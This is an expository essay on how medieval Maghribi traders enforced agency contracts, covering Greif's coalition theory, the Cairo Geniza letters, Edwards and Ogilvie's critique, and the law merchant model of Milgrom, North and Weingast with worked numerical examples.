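Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) give a simple example of the traders' problem in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, wants to sell goods in Palermo. He can sail there himself or send the goods to a trader there who will act as his agent. An agent saves him the cost and danger of the voyage. The agent unloads the ship, pays customs duties and bribes, stores the goods, and decides when to sell them, to whom and at what price.

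The merchant does not see the agent's dealings abroad. If the agent sells the goods for 100 dinars and reports 80, he can keep the other 20. But a low figure may also be honest. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, cites letters showing that the proceeds also depended on the condition of the goods on arrival, the bribe at the port, the cost of delivery and losses to thieves. Ships could also miss their destination, as when one bound for Sicily ended its voyage in Libya.

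Economists call this an agency problem. A merchant who expects the agent to cheat will not send the goods, so an honest agent loses business too. The agent therefore needs to make his promise of honesty believable before the goods leave Fustat.

Greif thought the courts could do little to help. Jewish law, as the scholar Maimonides later set it out, did not let a merchant sue an agent simply for bringing back goods worth 1 in exchange for 100. In 1095 an agent who had received 70 dinars reported that he had lost all but 20 of them. The merchant was certain the agent had cheated him but could not sue. The missing 50 dinars would have supported a middle-class family for about one and a half to two years, by historians' estimates of household spending.

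### Why the letters survive

A geniza is a room where Jews deposit discarded writings that may contain the name of God. The Cairo Geniza, which belonged to a synagogue in Fustat, was unusual because it also held large numbers of everyday papers, including business letters, accounts, contracts, court records and prescriptions. Many Maghribi traders joined this synagogue, and a letter of 1030 expresses pleasure at the arrival of some of them. The traders usually wrote in Arabic, using Hebrew characters.

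S. D. Goitein, one of the two leading historians of the Geniza papers, estimated that they included about 1,200 more or less complete business letters by Jewish long-distance traders from the eleventh to the thirteenth centuries. Moshe Gil, the other, published 818 documents concerning known traders, mostly from the eleventh century. Gil's documents are mainly letters between merchants and agents, with 55 accounts and 26 court documents, according to Greif's *The Maghribi traders* (2012). Goitein thought Maghribis wrote at least 80% of the Geniza's business letters.

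Nobody deposited the papers systematically, and no trader's full correspondence survives, so a historian may have an accusation without the reply, or a complaint with no record of the outcome.

### The rules of the coalition

Greif called the traders' arrangement a coalition and described it as an unwritten contract. Members hired only other members as their agents, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated another member. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, an agent could cheat him without harming the agent's own reputation. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, wrote that the traders treated an agent as a cheater only until he compensated the merchant he had wronged.

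Permission to cheat a trader who had himself cheated was a serious threat because most Maghribi traders both sent out their own goods and handled other people's. Greif found that 71% of those who appear repeatedly in the documents did both, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who stole from a merchant therefore risked the goods and money he had in other traders' hands, as well as his future work as an agent.

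In Greif's account, each merchant chose his own agents, using news from his correspondents. Two of the leading traders had more than 550 associates between them. Greif does not suggest that the traders met to agree on each boycott. The boycott could work without every member knowing about every offence, as long as a merchant could find out about an agent before hiring him.

Historians dispute this account. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that any of Greif's examples shows a coalition operating, and Greif has defended each example. Goldberg's *Making Reputation Work* (2011) re-examines how reputation worked among the same merchants.

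### The accusation against Abun ben Sadaqa

Greif's best-known example concerns Abun ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi agent in Jerusalem in the mid-eleventh century. Other traders heard that he had embezzled money from a "Maghribi elder". Abun defended himself in a letter to Hayyim, a trader from Palermo with whom he had done business.

Abun wrote that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters and that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". He cursed whoever had written to Hayyim based on talk at a gathering held by the head of the Jewish academy in Jerusalem. He also feared that his opponents would take the story to the Muslim authorities. He asked Hayyim to greet "all our friends, the Maghribi travelers, each one by name", and signed with a surname that indicated his North African birthplace. Greif interprets the greeting and signature as attempts by Abun to show that he still belonged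 to the group.

According to Greif's 1993 article, the traders resumed business with Abun only after he reached a compromise with the offended merchant and paid him compensation. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the area would go into partnership with him. If he wrote this letter after the settlement, paying compensation did not fully restore his position.

The letter is good evidence that news of an accusation travelled and that Abun suffered for it, but weaker evidence that merchants with no stake in the matter punished him. Gil believed that the money came from the estate of a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem, and Greif notes that this man was Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim was an injured party, and his coldness towards Abun would be unsurprising even without a coalition. Greif's case rests more on Abun's complaint that many other people had rejected him.

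### The wage that keeps an agent honest

Greif's 1993 article explains the boycott with a mathematical model, which Harbord's *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (2006) restates in simpler notation. The model has more agents than merchants, and each merchant can hire one agent per period. Because the agent holds the goods, he is sure of his wage but can also steal. All agents are equally willing to cheat if it is profitable. A merchant may have to part with an honest agent for reasons that neither controls, such as bankruptcy or a change in trade routes.

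The agent stays honest if:

W + δ[(1 − τ)V + τU] ≥ α + δC

The left side is what he can expect from honesty, and the right side is what he can expect from stealing once. The symbols mean the following:

- W is his wage for the period.
- α is what he gains by cheating.
- δ is the discount factor, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.
- τ is the chance that he and the merchant have to part even though he was honest.
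- V is the value of all his present and future earnings if he is honest and has a job.
- U is the same value if he is honest and looking for a job.
- C is the same value if he is out of work and other merchants know that he cheated.

U depends on h, the chance that an honest agent without a job finds one in a given period. If members never hire cheats, C is only what a man can earn outside the coalition. When those outside earnings are zero, the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest is:

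W* = α[1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτH], where H = h/[1 − δ(1 − h)]

H is the share of an employed agent's prospects that an honest agent keeps when he loses his job.

Suppose an agent can steal 100 coins, the discount factor is 0.9, one job in five ends through bad luck each period, and an honest agent without a job has an even chance of finding one. H is then about 0.91, and the lowest wage that keeps the agent honest is 11.6 coins. An honest agent gets 11.6 coins now and future work worth 88.4 coins today, which together equal the 100 he could steal. A slightly higher wage would make him strictly prefer honesty.

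If only the victim shuns the thief, other merchants will hire him as readily as an honest agent looking for work, so C equals U. The merchant then has to pay at least 64 coins to keep his agent honest.

This difference can decide whether the merchant hires an agent. If he would earn 80 coins without an agent and 120 before wages with one, he can pay the agent at most 40. He will hire one if the whole group boycotts cheats, but not if he would have to punish a cheat alone.

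The table shows the lowest wage for three values of h, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that an honest agent finds a job in a given period | Lowest wage if all merchants shun a cheat | Lowest wage if only the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5 | 35.2 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 64.0 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 92.8 |

When all merchants refuse to hire an agent who has cheated one of them, better job prospects lower the wage needed to keep an agent honest, because an agent who cheats loses those prospects. If only the victim refuses, better prospects raise that wage, because the cheat can easily find another merchant to work for.

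### Why merchants who lost nothing would join

A merchant who was not cheated has a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat. In the worked example, he would have to pay the cheat 28 coins to keep him honest, compared with 11.6 for an agent with a clean record, because the cheat has less to lose by stealing again. Either man might lose the job through bad luck, but only the agent with a clean record could then expect to find another.

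In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who has lost nothing gives up a period's profit to show support for the public standard, whereas Greif's merchant makes no sacrifice as long as he can find an honest agent to hire. Greif does not need to assume that cheats have worse characters than other men, or that the traders punished members who ignored the boycott.

The argument depends on what merchants expect one another to do. If they expect others to hire the cheat, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and they need not pay him more to keep him honest. They then have no reason to avoid him, and only the victim will shun him. Greif calls the expectation that everyone will shun a cheat a collectivist belief, and the expectation that only the victim and people close to the victim will do so an individualistic one. He attributes the first to the Maghribis and the second to the Genoese.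 The model allows both, so only the letters can show which belief the Maghribis held.

The same reasoning explains why members would prefer to hire other members. An outsider who does not expect other Maghribis to employ him has less to gain from a good reputation among them, so a merchant must pay him more to keep him honest.

### Compensation and false accusations

Harbord points out that the model gives a merchant too little reason to dismiss an agent who steals from him. If nobody else knows about the theft, the agent still has good prospects elsewhere, and the same wage will keep him honest in the next period. Finding a new agent takes time and effort, so the merchant will keep the old one. But if agents expect merchants to do this, they will all steal, and merchants will stop hiring them.

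Greif avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can see when an agent cheats. Harbord finds this hard to reconcile with the letters. In one, an agent says that the goods in his care belong to a certain trader and that nobody else knows it. Other merchants could hardly tell whether he had cheated that trader if they did not know he held the trader's goods.

Harbord's solution uses the compensation that Greif described but left out of his model. The victim now has a reason to dismiss the thief and tell others about the theft, since the thief must pay him to return to good standing. A thief who expects this will pay at once to keep his job. In the worked example, he would pay up to 88.4 coins rather than lose all his future work with the coalition. In one letter, the writer reports that a trader had released his agent from a debt in return for 100 dinars and asks the recipient to note this.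 Harbord reads the request as a sign that others could do business with the agent again.

Compensation also tempts merchants to accuse honest agents, much as Barron and Guo's workers threaten employers with bad reports. Greif mentions two safeguards. Agents did important business in front of other members and named these witnesses in their letters, and a merchant who accused an agent risked his own reputation. Harbord assumes that if a merchant was caught lying, agents could freely cheat him for one period. With the numbers above, false accusations are unprofitable if the traders expose at least 48% of them.

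Harbord also objects that Greif's model does not describe how the Maghribis worked. Many acted as agents for one another without pay, in arrangements that historians call formal friendships. For these traders, the "wage" would have to represent the favours that an honest agent could expect in return. Greif accepts that the model does not capture the complexity of the trade and uses it to derive predictions he can check against the documents.

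### Who decided what counted as cheating

In Greif's model, everyone can tell honesty from cheating, but real traders had to interpret an agent's conduct, often from a letter by someone with money at stake. Greif argues that the traders shared an understanding of how an agent should behave, but his theory does not specify which actions they considered cheating.

In one letter, an agent explained that he had acted as he did so that nobody could say he had done something without orders. Late payment of debts comes up often in the letters, but according to Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), the traders did not treat it as misconduct, probably because ready money was often short.

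An agent might also worry about conduct that was legal but looked bad. Around 1051 Khalluf ben Musa, a trader in Palermo, sold another merchant's pepper at a low price because he feared suspicion. He later sold his own pepper for more. By Greif's account he had no legal duty to compensate the other merchant, but he shared the gain with him. Khalluf was planning to do less business with this merchant, so Greif concludes that he was protecting his reputation among the other traders.

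Greif wrote that courts made cheating public, helped to define it, recorded agreements and encouraged compromises, but he doubted that they could force a distant agent to be honest. If he is right, the Jewish courts sometimes ruled publicly that an agent had cheated, and the traders punished him themselves.

In a dispute from around 1040, Yaqub ibn Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yaqub appealed several times to the court in Fustat and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya complained in a letter that people had turned against him and that his debtors were withholding payment. The head of the Jewish community in North Africa reassured him that Yaqub had made such claims before and that people remembered it. Yahya offered to obey any court decision because he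 only wanted to clear his name.

Greif concludes that Yahya valued the court for its influence on what other traders believed. This is close to the role that Hadfield and Weingast give a public verdict. But Yahya's debtors withheld his money because of an accusation, before any ruling, so a court that found him innocent could only have helped him after the punishment had begun.

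## What the Cairo letters show about the Maghribi traders

By the early 2000s, Greif's account of the Maghribi boycott had become a standard example in development economics. The World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with it and drew lessons for developing countries. In a 2008 working paper, Edwards and Ogilvie objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had critically examined the evidence behind the account, and they examined it themselves. They revised the paper in 2009 and published it as an article in 2012.

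Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition in action. They also argued that the traders had ample legal options. A trader could sue in a Jewish court or go on to a Muslim judge, and some debt disputes went as far as the sultan. Goitein had called informal cooperation between friends the main pattern of international trade, but added that such friends usually had one or more formal partnerships as well. Edwards and Ogilvie also found Maghribis doing business with Muslims and other outsiders, which they thought a closed coalition would have ruled out.

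### The disputed letters

Edwards and Ogilvie treat the accusation against Abun ben Sadaqa, the agent in Jerusalem, as mainly a legal matter. The English translation they cite places it in the "court" of the head of the Jewish academy, and they think people accused Abun of robbing the government. They add that the "Maghribi elder" whose money he supposedly took need not have been a trader. They also place Hayyim, the letter's intended recipient, in Alexandria, about 315 miles from Jerusalem, not in Sicily.

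Greif replied that the original word for "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abun also applied the word for "elder" to two known traders. Letters that Gil published later show that Hayyim was in Palermo in 1055 and 1056. But Greif's reading of the legal background has changed. In 2008 he wrote that the academy also served as a court of law, and that nobody knows whether Hayyim's informant heard a rumour or a formal complaint there. He also thought Abun's opponents might have gone to a Muslim court. The letter therefore does not rule out legal proceedings.

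The best evidence for a boycott is a sentence about Nahray ben Nissim, a leading trader in Fustat who had not answered Abun's letters. In Greif's translation, Abun excuses Nahray because "he does not want to risk the public exposure of an answer". In Edwards and Ogilvie's translation, Nahray is unwilling to "risk censure in my response", which could mean a rebuke from Abun himself. If Greif's translation is right, Nahray kept silent because he feared what other traders would think. Greif explains that traders treated letters as public, so writing to a man signalled a willingness to do business with him. Jessica Goldberg found in her 2005 dissertation, which Greif quotes, that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or gaining new ones.

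The two sides disagree about what set off the trouble for Yahya ben Musa, the Tunisian agent whose debtors stopped paying him. Edwards and Ogilvie say people turned on him after a power of attorney arrived in an unrelated matter. Greif replies that Yahya's letter and the court appeal by his accuser, Yaqub ibn Allan, concern the same dispute. He suggests they missed this because Yahya calls Yaqub by another name. But the power of attorney came with a third man's letter. Goitein thought this man was a creditor, though Greif objects that Goitein gave no evidence.

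Edwards and Ogilvie also point out that the unpaid money belonged to the estate of Yahya's late father. Greif had replaced the reference to the father with "[me]", and he defends this by arguing that Yahya was liable for his father's obligations anyway. The difference may matter more than Greif allows. A debtor who hears that several people have claims on an estate may hold on to his money until he knows whom to pay, and a dishonest debtor may use the scandal as an excuse. Neither debtor would be punishing Yahya for cheating a merchant, although both would give an agent reason to fear an accusation.

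Edwards and Ogilvie overstate this case when they say it shows courts enforcing agency agreements over long distances, because Yaqub's repeated appeals had not made Yahya pay.

They suggest that Khalluf ben Musa was generous over the pepper because he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership smoothly, and they note that the partnership later ended in litigation. Greif answers that the lawsuit was about the accounts and took place in 1063, twelve years after the gift. He also says that in 1051 Khalluf was ending only a formal friendship, which he could do without legal steps. Yet in Goitein's translation, Khalluf tells the same man that he would never have entered into "a partnership" with him if he had listened to what people said. The two men may have had both arrangements at once, as many traders did. A wish to part on good terms would explain the gift about as well as fear for his reputation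 would.

Edwards and Ogilvie infer from Khalluf's remark about what people said that traders did not trust gossip enough to act on it, and therefore that a boycott could not have worked. Greif thinks the gossip concerned the man's skill at selling goods, not his honesty.

Another letter from Palermo, written around 1050, defends Nahray's agent there and reports that the quarrel between the two worries everyone. Greif's theory predicts this worry, because a suspected cheat costs more to employ. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the agent represented the merchants in a semi-public role, which would make any quarrel involving him their concern. Greif replies that the text calls him only "our respectable elder". On either reading, people outside the quarrel cared about it, but the letter records no punishment.

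### How often traders took agents to court

Greif counted documents to test the claim that the traders relied on courts. He used Gil's two collections, of 745 and 73 documents, and a separate collection of 105 legal documents about partnerships.

| Documents | Number examined | Disputes between merchants and overseas agents |
|---|---|---|
| Court documents in Gil's main collection | 29 of 745 | 3, or up to 6 with deeds that may have settled such disputes |
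| Every tenth document in both of Gil's collections | 83 | 1 in the 2008 count, 2 in the 2012 count |
| Partnership documents about long-distance trade | About 35 of 105 | No clear case |

By these figures, court documents about agency disputes make up 0.4% to 0.8% of Gil's main collection. The count in the random sample rose between the two replies because Greif added Yaqub's appeal against Yahya. He considers this case good evidence for a boycott, and it is also one of the few in which a merchant took an agent to court.

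Seventeen of the 29 court documents had nothing to do with trade, and 13 of those concerned the estates of dead traders. Jewish law dictated how to divide an estate, so a merchant whose partner had died had to go to court whether he trusted courts or not. Greif says that Edwards and Ogilvie repeatedly use such cases as evidence that merchants chose to enforce their agreements in court. Four of the five cases they cite to show that courts checked traders' accounts concern estates. They also write that the authorities sent soldiers to make Maghribi debtors pay. In one of the incidents they cite, the crew of a Muslim ship sent the soldiers after a Maghribi trader who was late in paying the crew.

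Greif also complains that the 2012 article makes a few cases look like many. Its references contain at most four agency disputes between Maghribis that reached a court. By his count, the article refers to one of them thirteen times and describes it in nine different ways.

Yahuda ben Musa of Alexandria formed a partnership around 1075 with Abraham ben Faraj, who then avoided him and sent neither accounts nor money. In 1085 Yahuda heard that Abraham was in Fustat and appointed someone to sue him there. Greif stresses the ten-year wait, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had not frightened Abraham much. But Greif admitted in 2008 that the threat of a bad reputation had not worked either, and Yahuda did eventually turn to a court.

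Edwards and Ogilvie replied to the counts in 2012 by arguing that the surviving papers are biased. The custom of depositing papers in a geniza applied to Hebrew script, and Muslim courts used Arabic script, so records of lawsuits in those courts may not have survived. Greif answers that many papers in Arabic script survived, including 159 legal documents in one published collection. Nahray appears in both Jewish and Muslim courts in matters such as estates, but never in a dispute with an agent. This makes it unlikely that many agency lawsuits have disappeared from the record.

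However, Greif himself argued in 2012 that a small number of lawsuits is consistent with either an effective court or an ineffective one. Agents may have behaved well because they feared being sued. The terms on which traders worked are better evidence. Of the text on agency dealings that Goldberg could classify, about three-quarters concerns formal friendships, which involved no legal contract. Greif found that in a third of the partnership contracts for long-distance trade, merchants gave up some or all of their right to sue by declaring that the agent's word was as good as that of two valid witnesses.

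The two sides also disagree about what kind of institution the Jewish court was. Edwards and Ogilvie call it formal and public because it served all Jews, not only the Maghribi traders. Greif describes it as an extension of a community the traders belonged to. Traders often sat as lay judges, and Goitein thought the court was largely a merchants' court in business matters. The state authorised it, but it could impose few penalties without help from the Muslim authorities or the community. It therefore falls between a public-order and a private-order institution, and a trader could use it without relying much on a ruler's force.

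### Business with outsiders

Greif's theory predicts that a small number of agents would come from outside the group. He found two Muslims among 97 associates of Nahray. He also checked the examples in Edwards and Ogilvie's 2012 article and found six to ten Muslim agents or partners and at least 550 Maghribi ones, a ratio of 1.1% to 1.8%. In Genoa, by contrast, a third of the people involved in long-distance trade in 1190–92 were foreigners or came from nearby towns.

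The two figures define outsiders differently. The Genoese figure includes merchants from the next town, while the Maghribi figure includes only Muslims and leaves out Jews from other communities. The Maghribi figure shows that Maghribis rarely worked with Muslim agents, even though Jews and Muslims cooperated a good deal in other matters. It doesn't show that fear of a boycott was the reason, since family ties and habit could have had the same effect.

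### How the positions changed

In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a web page on the dispute, Greif describes three successive positions taken by his critics. In 2008 they wrote that the legal system was the traders' "main contract-enforcement mechanism". In 2009 they wrote that traders used it alongside reputation and repeated dealings between the same two people. By 2012 they held that traders used the courts as a last resort, and that "no sensible conclusions" were possible about the courts' relative importance. Greif complains that the first and last versions have almost identical abstracts and conclusions, even though one rests on the surviving documents and the other says those documents are unrepresentative.

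In their 2012 article, Edwards and Ogilvie call their view "very different" from Greif's because they see the traders as a loose network whose members also dealt with outsiders and went to court, much as European merchants did. They accuse Greif of trying to "resurrect" the idea that courts were unimportant for agency. Greif replies that he had always said the traders used courts for various purposes.

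The critics mostly changed their emphasis. In their 2008 paper, they already accepted that informal pressure supported the courts, and they conceded that the Maghribis seem to have used "a form of collective punishment". By 2012 both sides accepted that the traders cared about their reputations in a wider group and sometimes went to court. They still disagreed about whether this made the Maghribis different from the merchants of Genoa.

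Greif's most interesting evidence is a comparison of traders' letters from Cairo and Genoa. About 15% of the text of the Cairo letters is about other traders' behaviour, while a historian who read thousands of letters in a Genoese family archive found none that gave an outsider the details of a deal. But the Genoese letters date from the sixteenth century, about five hundred years after the Cairo letters, so they are weak evidence of how Genoese merchants behaved in the twelfth century.

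### Goldberg's study of the correspondence

Both sides cite Goldberg, a historian who has studied the merchants' papers in more detail than either. For her 2005 dissertation, she hand-coded a random 15% of about 900 documents and used software to measure how much of the text dealt with each subject. Just over 1% of the text concerned legal action of any kind, including threats. Other traders' behaviour was the largest subject after reports of transactions. She concluded that the merchant community, not the legal system, did much of the enforcement, particularly between merchants and agents.

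These results favour Greif, but others fit his theory less well. According to Greif's summary of Goldberg's findings, the traders wrote even less about the danger of agents cheating than about legal action. They wrote much more about how to tell good associates from bad ones. A word for a man's honour appears in about 1% of the documents, and a word for his skills and connections in about 4%. Goldberg inferred that reputation mainly affected the terms an agent could get. If so, an agent would want a good name more because it brought him better business than because he feared a boycott. Greif answers that traders could write about reputation without using either word.

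Goldberg also questions who belonged to the group. The traders often wrote of "our companions", which Greif understood to mean the Maghribis. She thinks it referred to Arab Jewish traders more widely. Greif accepts that this is possible but says his main argument would still hold.

In 2011 Goldberg judged that much of the criticism of Greif was valid, but that the business community did use its power as a group to enforce agreements, though this power played a rather different role from the one he had proposed. She wrote that the evidence for reputation "cannot be so easily dismissed as Edwards and Ogilvie suggest". Her book *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* (2012) draws on letters, accounts and courtroom testimony, and describes traders who used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms.

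### Later work on law and networks

Legal historians have since looked more closely at what Jewish law offered the traders. In the traditional account, as described in Reading Religion's review of Mark Cohen's *Maimonides and the Merchants*, Talmudic law dealt little with commerce, so merchants relied on reputation or went to Islamic courts. But Middle East Quarterly reports that Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman found from legal documents that the traders' partnerships followed Jewish legal models. Edwards and Ogilvie, relying on Goitein, had written that these partnerships typically took the Muslim form.

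A suitable contract did not ensure that a merchant could control a distant agent. According to the Jewish Review of Books' *Historical Agency*, another review of Cohen's book, informal agency was still widely used in the late twelfth century, when Maimonides compiled his code of Jewish law. Cohen notes that Maimonides tried to widen the legal options in agency relations. Greif takes this as a sign that earlier merchants had not relied on courts to control their agents.

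In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) uses more than 200 letters to explain how news could have travelled among the traders. She describes them as a small-world network, meaning clusters of people with close ties, joined by a few links between clusters. A merchant in Fustat might know only one correspondent in Palermo, but that man could ask everyone he knew there about an agent. Bernstein argues that such a network can support trade among large numbers of people who live far apart. Her account shows how trade might have worked with little or no help from public courts, but the shape of a network cannot establish that its members actually refused to hire agents who had cheated.

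### Reputation, punishment by outsiders and a closed group

Scholars debating the letters often merge three claims that need different evidence. The letters strongly support one of them, that reputation mattered. Samhun ben Daud, a trader in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone and were ruining his name. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that "everyone" meant everyone in his own city, because one translation adds "here". Even on that reading, letters from Egypt had damaged his standing in Tunisia.

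The claim that uninvolved merchants punished a wrongdoer has much weaker support. It depends mainly on Nahray's silence towards Abun, Abun's complaint that nobody would go into partnership with him, and Yahya's unpaid debts. Each has another possible explanation. Punishment is also hard to distinguish from caution. In Greif's model, a merchant avoids a known cheat because the man has lost his prospects of other work, but a real merchant may have thought that a man who had stolen once would steal again. The cheat would lose work either way, but a cautious merchant would not need to know what others would do.

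Almost nothing in the letters supports the claim that a closed group coordinated the punishment of cheating agents. The Maghribis once organised an embargo on Sicily, so they could act together, but no surviving letter records a joint decision to shun an agent. Greif denies ever claiming that the group was cohesive or exclusive in this way. But his 1989 article said that the merchants "agree never to employ an agent who cheated", which gave his critics some reason to read him that way.

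Greif does not think a shortage of recorded boycotts counts against his theory. If agents expected to be boycotted for cheating, few would cheat, and merchants would seldom have to carry out a boycott. In 2008 he compared this with the Cold War, when the threat of nuclear weapons could have prevented a conventional war without anyone using them. Edwards and Ogilvie object that this reasoning could prove the existence of any institution. Greif agrees that a model is not evidence, and says he tests his by checking its other predictions.

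If there were 30 boycotts and each had a 5% chance of leaving a surviving letter, the chance of finding no trace of any would be about 21%. With three boycotts, it would be about 86%. A lack of letters mentioning boycotts therefore suggests that they were rare, but it does not show whether the threat of a boycott worked or whether nobody ever made one.

More useful evidence would show how people behaved when they were tempted to cheat or had already cheated. Khalluf's gift is the kind of costly precaution people would take if the threat worked. A known cheat who kept finding partners would suggest that it didn't. Abraham ben Faraj, who kept his partner waiting for ten years, made a large profit from trade with Byzantine merchants, and Greif concludes that men cheated when the gain was exceptional. To test the boycott with this case, a historian would need to know whether other Maghribi traders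 had heard about the missing money and dealt with him anyway.

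## The private judge in the law merchant model

Checking on a stranger by letter, as the Maghribi traders did, becomes slow and expensive as the number of merchants grows and they no longer have contacts in common. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how merchants in a large trading community could punish cheats. They proposed a judge who kept a record of unpaid judgments but could not make anyone pay. They had the law merchant and the Champagne fairs in mind, though historians dispute whether such judges existed.

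The law merchant model starts from the question of why merchants would need a court at all. If they would shun a man who defied a judge, they could presumably shun a cheat without a judge.

### Why a good name is not enough

Two merchants who trade every month can keep each other honest, because either can stop dealing with a partner who cheats. If they trade only once, the victim cannot retaliate, but other merchants might do it for him. Milgrom and colleagues show that this can work even if no pair of merchants meets often. Each merchant deals honestly with a new partner unless that partner broke the rules in his last trade, in which case the merchant cheats him. A merchant who fails to punish an offender this way becomes an offender himself. Hadfield and Weingast's objection to penalties for people who fail to punish applies to this arrangement, which has no judge.

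It also requires each merchant to know what his partner did last time. Milgrom and colleagues show what happens without that knowledge in an extreme case, which amounts to two endless lines of merchants moving past each other in opposite directions. Each merchant trades once with each person he passes and never meets that person again. Nobody ahead of him can hear how he has behaved, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

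Merchants could identify past cheats if each had a full history of every other merchant, but providing those histories would be very expensive. Someone would also have to collect the information, and a victim has little reason to spend money documenting a loss he cannot recover. A merchant who checks his partner's past mostly protects other people, because the checking deters cheats from harming them.

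### The game in six steps

The judge's job is to make these tasks worth doing. In each period, two merchants meet and go through the following steps:

1. Each merchant may pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether his partner has any unpaid awards. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, and each chooses to be honest or to cheat.
3. A merchant who paid the fee in step 1 may now pay a further cost, C, to accuse his partner of cheating.
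4. The judge investigates and never makes a mistake. If the accuser was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards the accuser a sum, J.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be more, for example if he has to sell land in a hurry to raise the money.
6. The judge permanently records any award that the cheat has not paid.

If both merchants are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, they earn nothing, as if they had not traded. The discount factor δ is closer to 1 when merchants trade more often, because they wait less time for the next profit.

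Milgrom and colleagues then propose rules for the merchants to follow. A merchant with no unpaid awards always asks about his partner. If both have asked and both have clean records, they trade honestly; otherwise they do not trade. A victim always appeals, and a cheat with no earlier unpaid awards always pays.

Nobody can gain by breaking these rules at any step if:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

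The left side is the present value of the honest trade a merchant can expect in future, after the judge's fees. The award must cost the cheat no more than this, or he will give up future trade rather than pay. It must also cost him at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. The term f(C) ensures that the victim receives at least what the appeal costs him. The victim's loss, β, does not appear because it has already happened when he decides whether to appeal.

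### One set of numbers

Suppose each merchant earns 1 coin from an honest trade, while a merchant who cheats an honest partner earns 3 coins and the partner loses 2. Asking the judge costs 0.25 coins, an appeal costs 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.8. A fifth of what a cheat gives up is lost in the transfer, so an award of 1 coin costs him 1.25.

Future trade is then worth 0.75 × 0.8/0.2 = 3 coins. Cheating brings 2 coins more than honesty, so the award must cost the cheat between 2 and 3 coins. The table shows what happens under three awards when a merchant expects everyone else to follow the rules.

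| Award to the victim | Cost to the cheat | Would he pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 1.25 coins | Yes | Cheating still earns him 1.75 coins, so he cheats |
| 2 coins | 2.5 coins | Yes | Cheating earns him only 0.5 coins, so he is honest |
| 3 coins | 3.75 coins | No, because future trade is worth only 3 | The victim expects no money and does not appeal, so the cheat's record stays clean |

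The harshest award deters nobody from cheating, but with an award of 2 coins every merchant is honest, so nobody pays for an appeal or an award. Each merchant earns 0.75 coins a period, and the only cost of the system is the fee for asking the judge about a trading partner's record.

If the fee rose from 0.25 coins to 0.6, each merchant would still make a profit of 0.4 coins from honest trade, but all his future trade would be worth only 1.6 coins, so he would refuse to pay any award that cost him more than that. If he cheated and paid 1.6 coins, he would keep 1.4, more than the 1 coin he could earn honestly. No award would be both large enough to deter him and small enough that he would pay it, so honest trade would collapse even though everyone would profit from it. Less frequent trade can have the same effect. With the original fee and a discount factor of 0.7, future trade is worth 1.75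 coins, which is also too little.

Milgrom and colleagues argue that the system can work under much worse conditions. In their most extreme example, cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty, the fee takes a third of the profit from an honest trade, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. An appeal costs three times the profit from an honest trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, the system still works, but only just, because the victim gets back exactly what he spent on the appeal and the cheat is indifferent between paying and leaving the trade.

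### Why each step is worth taking

A merchant can appeal to the judge only if he has paid the fee to ask about his partner. If he skips the question, no later partner will find out, but his current partner knows that he has no remedy and can cheat him safely. He would save 0.25 coins and lose a profit of 1. The fee also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes.

*On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2001) gives a similar reason to limit protection to people who pay. If a private intermediary investigated and publicised all cheating, merchants who paid nothing would be as safe as his customers, and nobody would hire him. He does better by relying on his customers' complaints and not protecting anyone else.

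The merchants have to consult the record before they trade because the only penalty for not paying an award is losing future trades. A merchant who learned of an unpaid award after handing over his goods could no longer refuse to deal. His partner would also have had reason to cheat him, since a man with an unpaid award already expects no future trade and would lose none by cheating and ignoring a second award.

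For the same reason, merchants do not need to be public-spirited to shun him, since they are avoiding a partner who would probably cheat them. Hadfield and Weingast point out that in a version of this model, unlike in their own, the punisher loses nothing by punishing.

Appealing also benefits the victim. In the example, he spends 0.5 coins to recover 2. The cheat pays because 2.5 coins is less than the 3 he would lose by leaving the trade. If he refuses, the appeal creates the record that warns everyone else.

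The judge resolves the opening puzzle by telling merchants whom to shun, though enforcement still depends on their willingness to shun a cheat. In a review of the paper, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Almendares (2025) considers its most surprising result to be that a merchant needs to know only whether his partner has an unpaid award, and can ignore the rest of the partner's history. Almendares also asks when people should be able to clear their records. In the formal game, a cheat has one chance to pay before the entry becomes permanent.

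Milgrom and colleagues believe the system keeps costs low, since people in any arrangement that relies on boycotts have to be told whom to boycott. They acknowledge they cannot prove it is the cheapest such arrangement, because there are no good figures for what the alternatives cost.

### A judge who extorts merchants or takes bribes

A judge whose reports can end a merchant's career could use them to extort bribes. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest merchant and threatens to report falsely that the merchant has an unpaid award. To make the problem harder, they assume that the judge always carries out the threat if the merchant refuses and that the merchant cannot warn anyone.

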